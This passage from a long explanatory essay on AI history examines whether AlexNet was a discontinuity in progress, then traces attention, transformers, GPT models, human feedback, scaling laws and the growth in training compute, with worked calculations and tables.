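The team gave ImageNet more credit in the reprint than in the 2012 paper, calling Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient", the first labelled collection large enough to show what neural networks could do.

Companies moved quickly too. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, DNNresearch, so that a buyer would acquire it and hire the three of them. Google bought it within months for $44 million, according to Understanding AI. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were using deep networks widely by the time of the reprint.

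The sale also made Google the owner of AlexNet's original code. In 2020 Hsu asked Krizhevsky whether the Computer History Museum could publish it. Krizhevsky referred him to Hinton, who was then working at Google, and the negotiations took five years. Part of the work was finding the right version, since the code had changed many times and most online copies called "AlexNet" were reconstructions from the paper. The museum released the 2012 version in March 2025.

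## Whether AlexNet was a jump or a point on a trend

People who expect AI to advance in sudden leaps often point to AlexNet. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and then by 9.4 points in 2012, when AlexNet won. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about the future of AI, found the leap fairly modest, equal to three to six years of progress at once.

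### Measuring a jump in years

In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which a result arrives early:

discontinuity = (gain since the last result ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

If a measure has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since it took five years, the discontinuity is 95 years. For AlexNet, the earlier gain was 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year and the new gain was 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points in one year, so the discontinuity is 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1, or 2.9 years.

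AI Impacts doubted that error rates fall in a straight line. Going from 50% to 49% should be much easier than going from 2% to 1%, although both are drops of one point. The group therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which treats every halving as equal, and with its inverse, which is the number of photographs a program labels for each mistake it makes. The results in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* are 3, 4 and 6 years, and the best scores from each contest reproduce them:

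| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years |

The calculation uses 16.4% because the 15.3% on ImageNet's results page depended on extra training data. Using 15.3% would raise the three results to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, so this choice matters less than the choice of scale.

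AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it puts a technology more than ten years ahead of its trend, and large if more than a hundred. AlexNet falls short of both thresholds on every scale. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 technological trends, 20 of which had at least one substantial jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed 2,085 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably much rarer elsewhere. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of more than ten years.

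### How much two contests can show

The trend before AlexNet is based only on the change between two contests. AI Impacts does not measure a discontinuity when there are fewer than two earlier points, so AlexNet only just qualifies. The group calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

Small changes to the 2011 score would greatly change the size of the discontinuity. If Xerox had won that year with 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same method would give discontinuities of about 8, 10 and 14 years on the three scales, and AlexNet would count as a substantial jump on two of them. If Xerox had scored 23.4%, the discontinuity would be under two years on all three.

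The dog breeds added in 2012 also complicate the comparison. The Xerox team and its French partners reported that their new training method improved results on the checking images by about 2% compared with the previous year's, yet their contest error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%, so the 2012 photographs were probably harder. A cleaner comparison uses the 2010 test images throughout. On those, the error was 28.2% for the 2010 winner, 25.7% for the best method published in 2011, and 17.0% for a single AlexNet. This gives 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years, which are slightly smaller figures, partly because the contest entry averaged five networks, but they support AI Impacts' finding.

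There is also a case for a larger number. Eight entries from three rival teams in 2012 had error rates between 26.2% and 27.3%, which suggests that hand-designed features were near their limit. The error fell by one point a year from the 2010 winner to the best such system of 2012. AlexNet's error was 9.8 points lower than that system's, so at that rate the old methods would have needed about ten more years to catch up, or 13 and 17 years on the other two scales. The dog breeds inflate these figures, and this calculation measures AlexNet's lead over its rivals rather than over the previous record. With so little data, neither approach is reliable to within a factor of two.

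### Compute and error on either side of 2012

AlexNet did not stand out for the amount of computation it used. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include these networks:

| Date | Network | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | Johns Hopkins, language model | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| September 2011 | Schmidhuber's laboratory, handwritten digits | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| June 2012 | Toronto, earlier ImageNet network with dropout | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |
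| July 2012 | Google, learning visual features without labels | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| September 2012 | **AlexNet** | **4.7 × 10¹⁷** |
| December 2012 | Schmidhuber's laboratory, image segmentation | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

AlexNet took nine times as much compute as the largest network listed for 2011, but Google had used even more two months earlier. The record in this table grew 11-fold between September 2010 and July 2012. At Epoch AI's long-run average of 4.4-fold a year, it would have grown about 14-fold, so the record was, if anything, slightly behind the trend. (The table includes only notable models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate, so it may miss some large ones.) AlexNet's advantage must have come mostly from how Krizhevsky used the compute.

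The ImageNet contests after 2012 make AlexNet look less like a single jump. Progress should return to its old rate after an isolated jump, but it stayed well above the 2011 rate. Relative to the year before, the winning error rate fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014. The 2012 drop was the largest in percentage points, but the 2014 drop was proportionally larger.

This looks more like a change of slope, with a moderate jump at the start. Someone in 2011 who expected the error to keep shrinking by 9% a year would have predicted about 20% for 2014. It was actually 6.7%, which the old rate would not have reached until 2026. AI Impacts found similar changes elsewhere. The aircraft speed record rose by 16 miles an hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, and by 129 a year after that. If a forecaster misses a change of slope, the forecast error grows every year,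 whereas the error from missing a single jump stays about the same size.

### Crossing the human range

Another way to judge speed is by how long programs took to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people (researchers and their friends) tried the task with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%.

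The trained human level came from Russakovsky and her colleagues, who tested two people. Both learned many of the 1,000 categories and practised on a few hundred photographs before the test. The better of the two labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. Google's 2014 network got 6.8% wrong on the same images.

By this measure, programs took more than 14 years to reach the beginner's level, counting from LeNet in 1998 to AlexNet in 2012. They passed the trained person only three years later, in 2015, when a 152-layer Microsoft network reached an error rate of 4.5%.

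The three-year figure depends heavily on who took the tests. The 2011 winner already matched the worst of the five beginners, and no contest winner beat the best of them until 2014, so the crossing took anywhere from one to four years. The upper end depends on one person, who made about 77 mistakes. Chance could move that person's error rate by about a point in either direction, so 4.5% isn't clearly better. Evidence on human accuracy was still so limited that Shankar and colleagues spent a year comparing a wide range of models with five trained people for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020).

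Still, under any of these choices, programs took much less time to go from untrained to trained human performance than they took to reach the untrained level. This doesn't require a jump, because steady progress can also cross a narrow range quickly. But a program that does worse than an untrained person may be only a few years from matching a trained one, which leaves people little time to react.

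### Performance, belief and investment

Much of the disagreement about AlexNet comes from treating different kinds of jump as one. Performance on ImageNet jumped by a few years' worth of progress. Researchers' beliefs changed far more abruptly. Only one of the six teams in the 2012 competition used a neural network, and a year later almost everyone did. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short collection of charts of this period, notes that new techniques rarely take over so quickly.

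Belief can change faster than performance because researchers have to choose between methods. AlexNet's ten-point lead persuaded most of them to switch, whereas a one-point lead would probably have led to years of argument. They were also catching up on earlier evidence. DanNet had been winning contests since 2011, and anyone who had followed it closely had less reason to be surprised by AlexNet in Florence.

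Investment in computing power took longer to grow. AlexNet needed only two gaming graphics cards, and when Google soon bought its inventors' company, it was paying for people rather than computation. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists for 2013 used 5.5 times as much compute as AlexNet, close to a normal year's growth. By December 2014, the largest used about 640 times as much as AlexNet. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of a separate trend to late 2015, when companies began to train models that needed 10 to 100 times more compute than others.

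Confidence in deep learning jumped sharply in 2012, while performance improved moderately and spending on computation did not jump until two or three years later. Because of that delay, AlexNet is a poor example of a breakthrough that gives nobody time to respond. But a moderate improvement on one test was enough to redirect a field, and the largest effects on spending did not appear in the 2012 figures.

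### Steps and slopes since 2023

Recent language models show a similar mixture. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the jump itself is less certain.

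The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on this kind of task, but there was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

AI Impacts' method gives a rough size for the jump to reasoning models. On the Epoch AI index of overall capability, the best model in June 2024 scored 130.0, and o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 that September. If the earlier trend was 6 points a year, as is typical of models without reasoning, the discontinuity is 0.9 years. If it was 3 points a year, the rate between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the June 2024 record, the discontinuity is 2 years. Both estimates are smaller than AlexNet's discontinuity, although that was measured on a very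 different scale.

The same index contains a plateau. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher, far less than the margin of error. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this the longest any model has held the top of the index. Progress then became much smoother. From January 2025 to June 2026, companies set 11 new records, none more than 3.2 points above the last, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year.

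Frequent releases explain part of this smoothness. An annual contest held every December from 2023 would have recorded scores of 126.2, 142.7 and 155.1, which look like two large jumps. ImageNet was also an annual contest, so Krizhevsky's year of adjustments appeared in its results all at once. The Toronto group had trained a network on ImageNet by June 2012 with a little over half of AlexNet's compute. If the group had published its error rate every month, the fall from 25.8% to 16.4% might have looked much more gradual.

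## From AlexNet to large language models

AlexNet took an image of fixed size and chose one of 1,000 labels for it. Language rarely fits that pattern, because questions and answers can be any length. Researchers took about ten years to get from AlexNet to large language models. They solved a series of fairly specific problems along the way, mostly without aiming to build a chatbot.

### Translation and the first use of attention

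*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), published two years after AlexNet, described networks trained at Google to translate English into French. The system used two long short-term memory networks, the recurrent design from 1997. The first took in the English sentence one word at a time, updating a list of 8,000 numbers after each word. The second started from the final list and produced French words one at a time, using each word as input for the next, until it produced an end marker. This design allowed both sentences to vary in length.

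One GPU was too slow, so the team put each of the network's four layers on a separate GPU, much as Krizhevsky had split AlexNet over two. Training took about ten days. Five such networks, averaged together, scored 34.8 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. A conventional system built from many separately tuned parts scored 33.3, and the best system of the time scored 37.0.

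Feeding in the English sentence backwards raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues thought this worked because it put the first English words close to the first French ones, so the error signal had a shorter distance to travel. A gain of almost five points from such a crude trick suggests that distance between related words was still a serious problem.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, blamed the single list of numbers, which had to hold a sentence of 50 words as well as one of five. Their network kept a separate list hⱼ for every English word. Before producing French word i, it used a weighted sum of all these lists:

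cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 and show how relevant each English word is to the French word being produced. A small extra network calculates them, and backpropagation trains it along with everything else, so nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one. This method is called attention. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weight was on "Area" for "zone", then on "Economic" for "économique", and then on "European" for "européenne".

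Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. Translation quality dropped sharply on longer sentences without attention, but the network that used it showed no decline even at 50 words or more. A version trained for longer reached 28.5, still below the conventional system's 33.3, mostly because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, it scored slightly higher than the conventional system.

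### Residual connections

Researchers in the ImageNet contest kept adding layers to their networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that more layers could make a network worse. With one guess per image, an 18-layer network got 27.9% wrong and a 34-layer one got 28.5% wrong. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so memorisation was not the cause. In principle it should have been at least as good, since its extra layers could have passed their input on unchanged, but gradient descent couldn't find that solution.

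The remedy was to make passing the input on the default. If x is the input to a group of layers and F(x) is what they compute, the group's output becomes

y = x + F(x)

The layers now learn only a correction to x, and if no correction is needed, their weights can shrink towards zero. The change adds no weights to the network. The 34-layer version's error fell to 25.0%, and an average of several networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

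The connection also helps on the backward pass. The slope of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), so part of the error signal passes through undiminished, as it does in the memory cells of 1997. However, He and colleagues argued that vanishing gradients were probably not the problem in their plain networks, because the signals there stayed a healthy size. They left the exact cause open.

### The transformer

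Recurrent networks process a sentence in order. The calculation for the hundredth word can't begin until the one for the ninety-ninth has finished, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and relied on attention to connect the words. They called the result the transformer. Its central formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

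Each word starts as a list of numbers. The network multiplies this list by three sets of learned weights to get three shorter lists, called the word's query, key and value. Q, K and V are tables that hold these lists for all the words. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A high score means the key's word is relevant to the query's word. Softmax, the formula AlexNet used to produce its probabilities, turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for that word is the weighted sum of the values.

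Take the words "the dog barked", with queries, keys and values of two numbers each (so d = 2), and suppose the query for "barked" is (2, 1):

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.05 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (2, 1) | 5 | 3.54 | 0.85 | (4, 2) |
| barked | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.10 | (0, 3) |

The output for "barked" is 0.05 × (1, 0) + 0.85 × (4, 2) + 0.10 × (0, 3), or about (3.4, 2.0). Most of it comes from "dog", so the network's representation of "barked" now includes information about what did the barking. Without the division by √2, "dog" would get a weight of 0.94. Real queries are much longer and produce larger scores. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from pushing nearly all the weight onto one word, which would make the slope of softmax almost zero and stall learning.

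The network does the same calculation for "the" and "dog" at the same time. It also runs each calculation eight times in parallel with different learned weights, so that different sets of weights can do different things, such as linking verbs to their subjects. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each word's list to mark the word's position. After each attention step, every word's list goes through a small two-layer network with ReLUs. Both steps have residual connections, and the original transformer stacked six such layers to take in a sentence and six more to produce the translation.

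The Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German translation, two points above the best earlier result, and 41.8 on English to French after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. A smaller version, trained for 12 hours, also beat every earlier system on German. Attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. This hardly mattered for single sentences, but the amount of computation became a problem when people wanted models to work with whole books.

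### Next-word prediction and the GPT series

Translation networks learn from pairs of sentences, which are in limited supply. A network can also learn from plain text, which is almost unlimited, by predicting the next word. Given "the dog buried its", for example, it might have to predict "bone". Every position in every document provides another example, with the right answer already in the text. The error is the one AlexNet used, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. In practice, networks predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in the same way.

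Predicting the next word well is harder than it sounds because it takes several kinds of knowledge. Grammar helps with most sentences, but completing "the capital of Australia is" requires knowing the fact, and predicting the last line of a worked sum requires arithmetic.

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained OpenAI's first GPT, a 12-layer transformer, in this way on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained the same network on labelled examples of each task, often with just three passes through the data. This still required labels, but far fewer of them. The network set records on 9 of 12 datasets, mostly beating specialised designs. Accuracy on a test of choosing the right ending for a story rose from 77.6% to 86.5%.

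GPT-2 did without the second stage, training on a particular task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a network with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. It could answer some questions, summarise and translate, though much less well than specialised systems. It also made errors about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse and released it in stages.

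GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For instance, the input might contain a few English words with their French translations, then another English word to translate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit. The last score beat systems trained specifically for the test. Larger models gained more from examples. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

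GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the text itself supplied the correct answer for each one. ImageNet's 14 million labels had taken two years of paid work. People still did much of the work behind the language models, by writing the text and, for GPT-2, by choosing which pages were worth linking to. But they did it for their own reasons, and nobody had to pay them.

### Human feedback and reasoning

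A network that predicts web text doesn't necessarily answer questions. A list of questions on a web page often continues with another question, so that may be the most likely continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers described how they dealt with this. People first wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 trained on those. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that matched the rankings:

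P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula is the logistic curve from 1986. If A scores one point more than B, it gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Finally, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. People preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method.

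The remaining limit was computation. A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, however hard the problem is, so it can spend more computation on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and they learn through reinforcement learning which steps lead to good answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that the accuracy of o1, the company's first reasoning model, rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. Its score on a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad placed it among the top 500 students in the United States.

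OpenAI didn't publish o1's training method. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, infers from the announcement that o1 learned to search for solutions within its own written reasoning, without a separate search program. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method along these lines. It mainly rewarded correct final answers in mathematics and programming, which a computer can check without people having to rank responses.

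### Image generators

Image generators also developed from these methods. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and others in Montreal introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real photographs. Backpropagation carries the second network's error signal back into the first, which learns to make more convincing fakes. The results could be very realistic, but training was unstable and the generator often produced only a few kinds of image. Diffusion models, proposed in 2015 and much improved by 2020, use a simpler task. The program adds random noise to a photograph, and the network learns to predict the noise, with an error based on squared differences, as in 1986. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Training on captions from the web instead of labels let users describe what they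 wanted. The systems that became popular in 2022, such as Stable Diffusion, combined convolutional layers, residual connections and attention.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had some evidence in advance that a model as large as GPT-3 would be worth building. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that three formulas predicted their error:

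L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the average of −ln p on test text. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of training tokens, and C is training compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula applies when the other two quantities do not limit performance. The network's shape hardly mattered, since a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the error by only a few per cent.

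Progress is predictable, but the exponents are small, so each improvement takes a large increase in scale. Doubling the parameters lowers the error by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute. GPT-3 was a test of the trend far beyond the range of the original data, and Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from it.

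Kaplan and colleagues also used their results to advise developers on how to use more compute, but their advice was wrong. They recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice for two years, building ever larger models and training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute.

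Hoffmann's team attributed the mistake mainly to the learning rate, which should fall to a low value by the end of training. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for all lengths of training, so measurements taken partway through a run looked worse than the results of a shorter run whose learning rate had fallen fully. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, gives a similar explanation. But in 2024 Tomer Porian and others reproduced both results and traced the difference between them to other causes, including the way Kaplan's team had counted computation in small models. The corrected advice holds under either explanation.

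Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a single formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. Kaplan's formulas had no equivalent of E, although his team noted that the trend had to flatten eventually.

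The constants in the paper were wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of its charts and found that the published formula didn't fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed, and rounding had made matters worse. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods implied about 20. The corrected version also gives about 20:

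L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

This version shows why Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their advice, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on about the same compute:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Error from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
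| Total, with the floor of 1.817 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher was larger than it needed to be and was trained on too little data. GPT-3 had the same problem, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

Developers today often deliberately ignore the 20-to-1 rule. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, the rule minimises error only for a fixed training budget, and a company with millions of users also pays every time someone uses the model. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match it if trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30% more compute, but each use would take half as much. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is more than 4,000 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

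Reinforcement learning is a bigger departure, because the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. The faster progress on Epoch AI's capability index came with reasoning models, so much of it probably comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning also brought smooth gains, but published no formula that outsiders could use.

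### Why error is easier to predict than ability

The formulas predict an average over billions of tokens, not performance on the particular tasks people care about. In the table, Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 13.9% instead of 13.5%. Yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points higher than Gopher. The formula could not have been used to predict whether the gain would be two points, seven or twenty.

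An ability can seem to appear suddenly partly because of how it is measured. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If it gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, it gets the full answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token, it gets the full answer right 11% of the time, at 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Anyone who records only full answers sees an ability appear from almost nothing, even though accuracy per token improves gradually. GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next largest model in its series, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% right.

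In 2022 Jason Wei and others listed dozens of such "emergent" abilities. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps disappeared when researchers used a measure that gave partial credit. Their finding is a good reason to doubt that anything abrupt happens inside the models. It is less reassuring for safety, because someone who wants working instructions for an attack needs the whole answer to be right.

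The mix of training data also matters. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, did worse than Chinchilla at predicting most kinds of text but better on mathematics problems. Training on human feedback can affect a model's usefulness far more than size does, as the preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter model shows.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes both predictable and unpredictable results. The company accurately predicted the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the success rate on a set of programming problems, so abilities can sometimes be predicted. But accuracy on one reasoning test had been falling as models grew, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

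### What carried over from 1986 and 2012

Today's language models combine old and new parts:

| Part | In 1986 or 2012 | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The method of the 1986 letter | The same method |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Used in both | Usually Adam, a variant that adjusts the step for each weight |
| Learned features for words | Six numbers per person in the family-tree network | 12,288 numbers per token in GPT-3 |
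| Softmax with an error of −ln p | AlexNet's output | The same, with tokens in place of labels |
| ReLU | Main reason AlexNet trained quickly | Used in the first transformer, then smoother versions |
| Dropout | Needed to limit memorisation | Used in GPT-1, less useful when text is rarely repeated |
| Several GPUs | Two gaming cards | Many thousands of specialised chips |
| Convolution | AlexNet's first five layers | Mostly gone, but every position still shares the same weights |

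Kaplan's team estimated that a transformer needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token in the forward pass and another 4 for the backward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much compute as the forward pass alone, the same ratio as for AlexNet. In a 2025 WBUR interview, *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong*, Hinton said that the learning procedure takes few lines of code but produces trillions of connection strengths.

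Attention and residual connections are the main additions to the network itself, but the change in what networks learn from may matter more. AlexNet learned one task from labels people made for that purpose, while a language model learns from text written for other reasons and then from rewards. An engineer from 1986 could quickly understand the mathematics of a transformer, but would probably not believe that predicting the next word could produce a system that writes software.

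### Hinton's small ancestor

In lectures, Hinton traces language models back to the 1986 family-tree network. He argues that both turn words into lists of features and use the interactions between those features to predict the next word.

The network did resemble a language model, in that each family fact was in effect a three-word sentence with the last word left to predict. But it had a vocabulary of only 36 items, always took two words as input, and didn't output probabilities. Hinton was trying to explain how concepts might be represented in the mind, not to model text. According to an annotation to his 1986 paper on the network, *Learning distributed representations of concepts*, he could only demonstrate sensible behaviour on one problem, because there was no theory to guarantee that it would extend to others.

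The goal of predicting text came from information theory and speech recognition. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how well people could guess the next letter of English text. Engineers working on speech recognition later built statistical language models by counting how often each word followed the previous two. These counts fail on combinations that never occurred in the training text, and most combinations don't occur, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words.

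In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues combined the two lines of work. Their network learned a list of features for each word and used the features of the last few words to calculate a probability for every possible next word. If "cat" and "dog" have similar features, training on a sentence about a cat also improves the network's predictions in sentences about dogs. By a standard measure of uncertainty, the network predicted text 24% better than the best counting methods on one collection and 8% better on another. Five passes through the larger collection took about three weeks on 40 processors.

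Bengio's 2003 paper credits Hinton's 1986 work with the idea of learned features, so the influence is documented. The family-tree network was one of several ancestors. The 2003 network resembles a small GPT much more closely than the family-tree network does, because it had the same task and kind of output as GPT and learned from real text.

### Whether language models needed AlexNet

Language models take surprisingly little of their technology from AlexNet. The 2003 network preceded AlexNet by nine years, and long short-term memory is older still. Attention came from translation research in Montreal. The successes in speech recognition also came before AlexNet, and video game sales had already funded the development of GPUs.

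Residual connections are the main exception. They are in every layer of every transformer, and researchers developed them to win the ImageNet contest, which AlexNet had made famous. But in the same year, Schmidhuber's laboratory published highway networks, which used a similar shortcut with adjustable gates, so somebody would probably have found a workable version without ImageNet, perhaps a little later.

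The case is stronger for people and money. Google bought the AlexNet team's company, and Sutskever built the 2014 translation system while working at Google. He then co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. The 2014 paper argued that if some setting of a large network's weights solves a problem, backpropagation will find it, given enough labelled data. Few people would have risked a company on that claim in 2011. Hsu makes the related point that success with images after success with speech suggested deep learning might be a general-purpose method.

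Language models benefited more from the belief that networks would keep improving as they grew than from AlexNet's design. Another success, by Cireşan's group or in speech recognition, could have spread the same belief. Without AlexNet, the transformer might have arrived a year or several years later, but there is little reason to think it would never have arrived.

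## Growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency since AlexNet

AlexNet is the usual starting point for measuring growth in AI, partly because Krizhevsky's team published enough detail for others to estimate how much computation its training took. The trends people have drawn from it differ widely. If the best-known one had continued to July 2025, the largest training run would have used about 35,000 times as much computation as it did.

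### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than 11-fold a year. Its main chart, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, showed a 300,000-fold increase in about five years. AlphaGo Zero was a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the increase would have been only sevenfold.

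OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. One was to multiply the number of operations for a single example by the number of examples and passes. The other was to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed that programs typically reach, which OpenAI assumed to be a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once, and from their employers' willingness to pay for them. Krizhevsky used two GPUs in 2012, while large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. OpenAI expected cost to stop the trend eventually, but thought growth could continue for several more years because the largest runs still used hardware worth less than $10 million. Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) warned that experiments growing at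 this rate would soon become unaffordable.

Carey was right. The company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, 153 months after AlexNet. That is time for 45.1 doublings at the 2018 rate, which gives

4.7 × 10¹⁷ × 2^45.1 ≈ 1.8 × 10³¹ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The 2018 trend would have passed that level in the spring of 2021. Even if Grok 4's training had cost only $100 million, a run 35,000 times as large would have cost $3.5 trillion at the same prices. OpenAI had estimated the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year.

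### The revised figure for AlphaGo Zero

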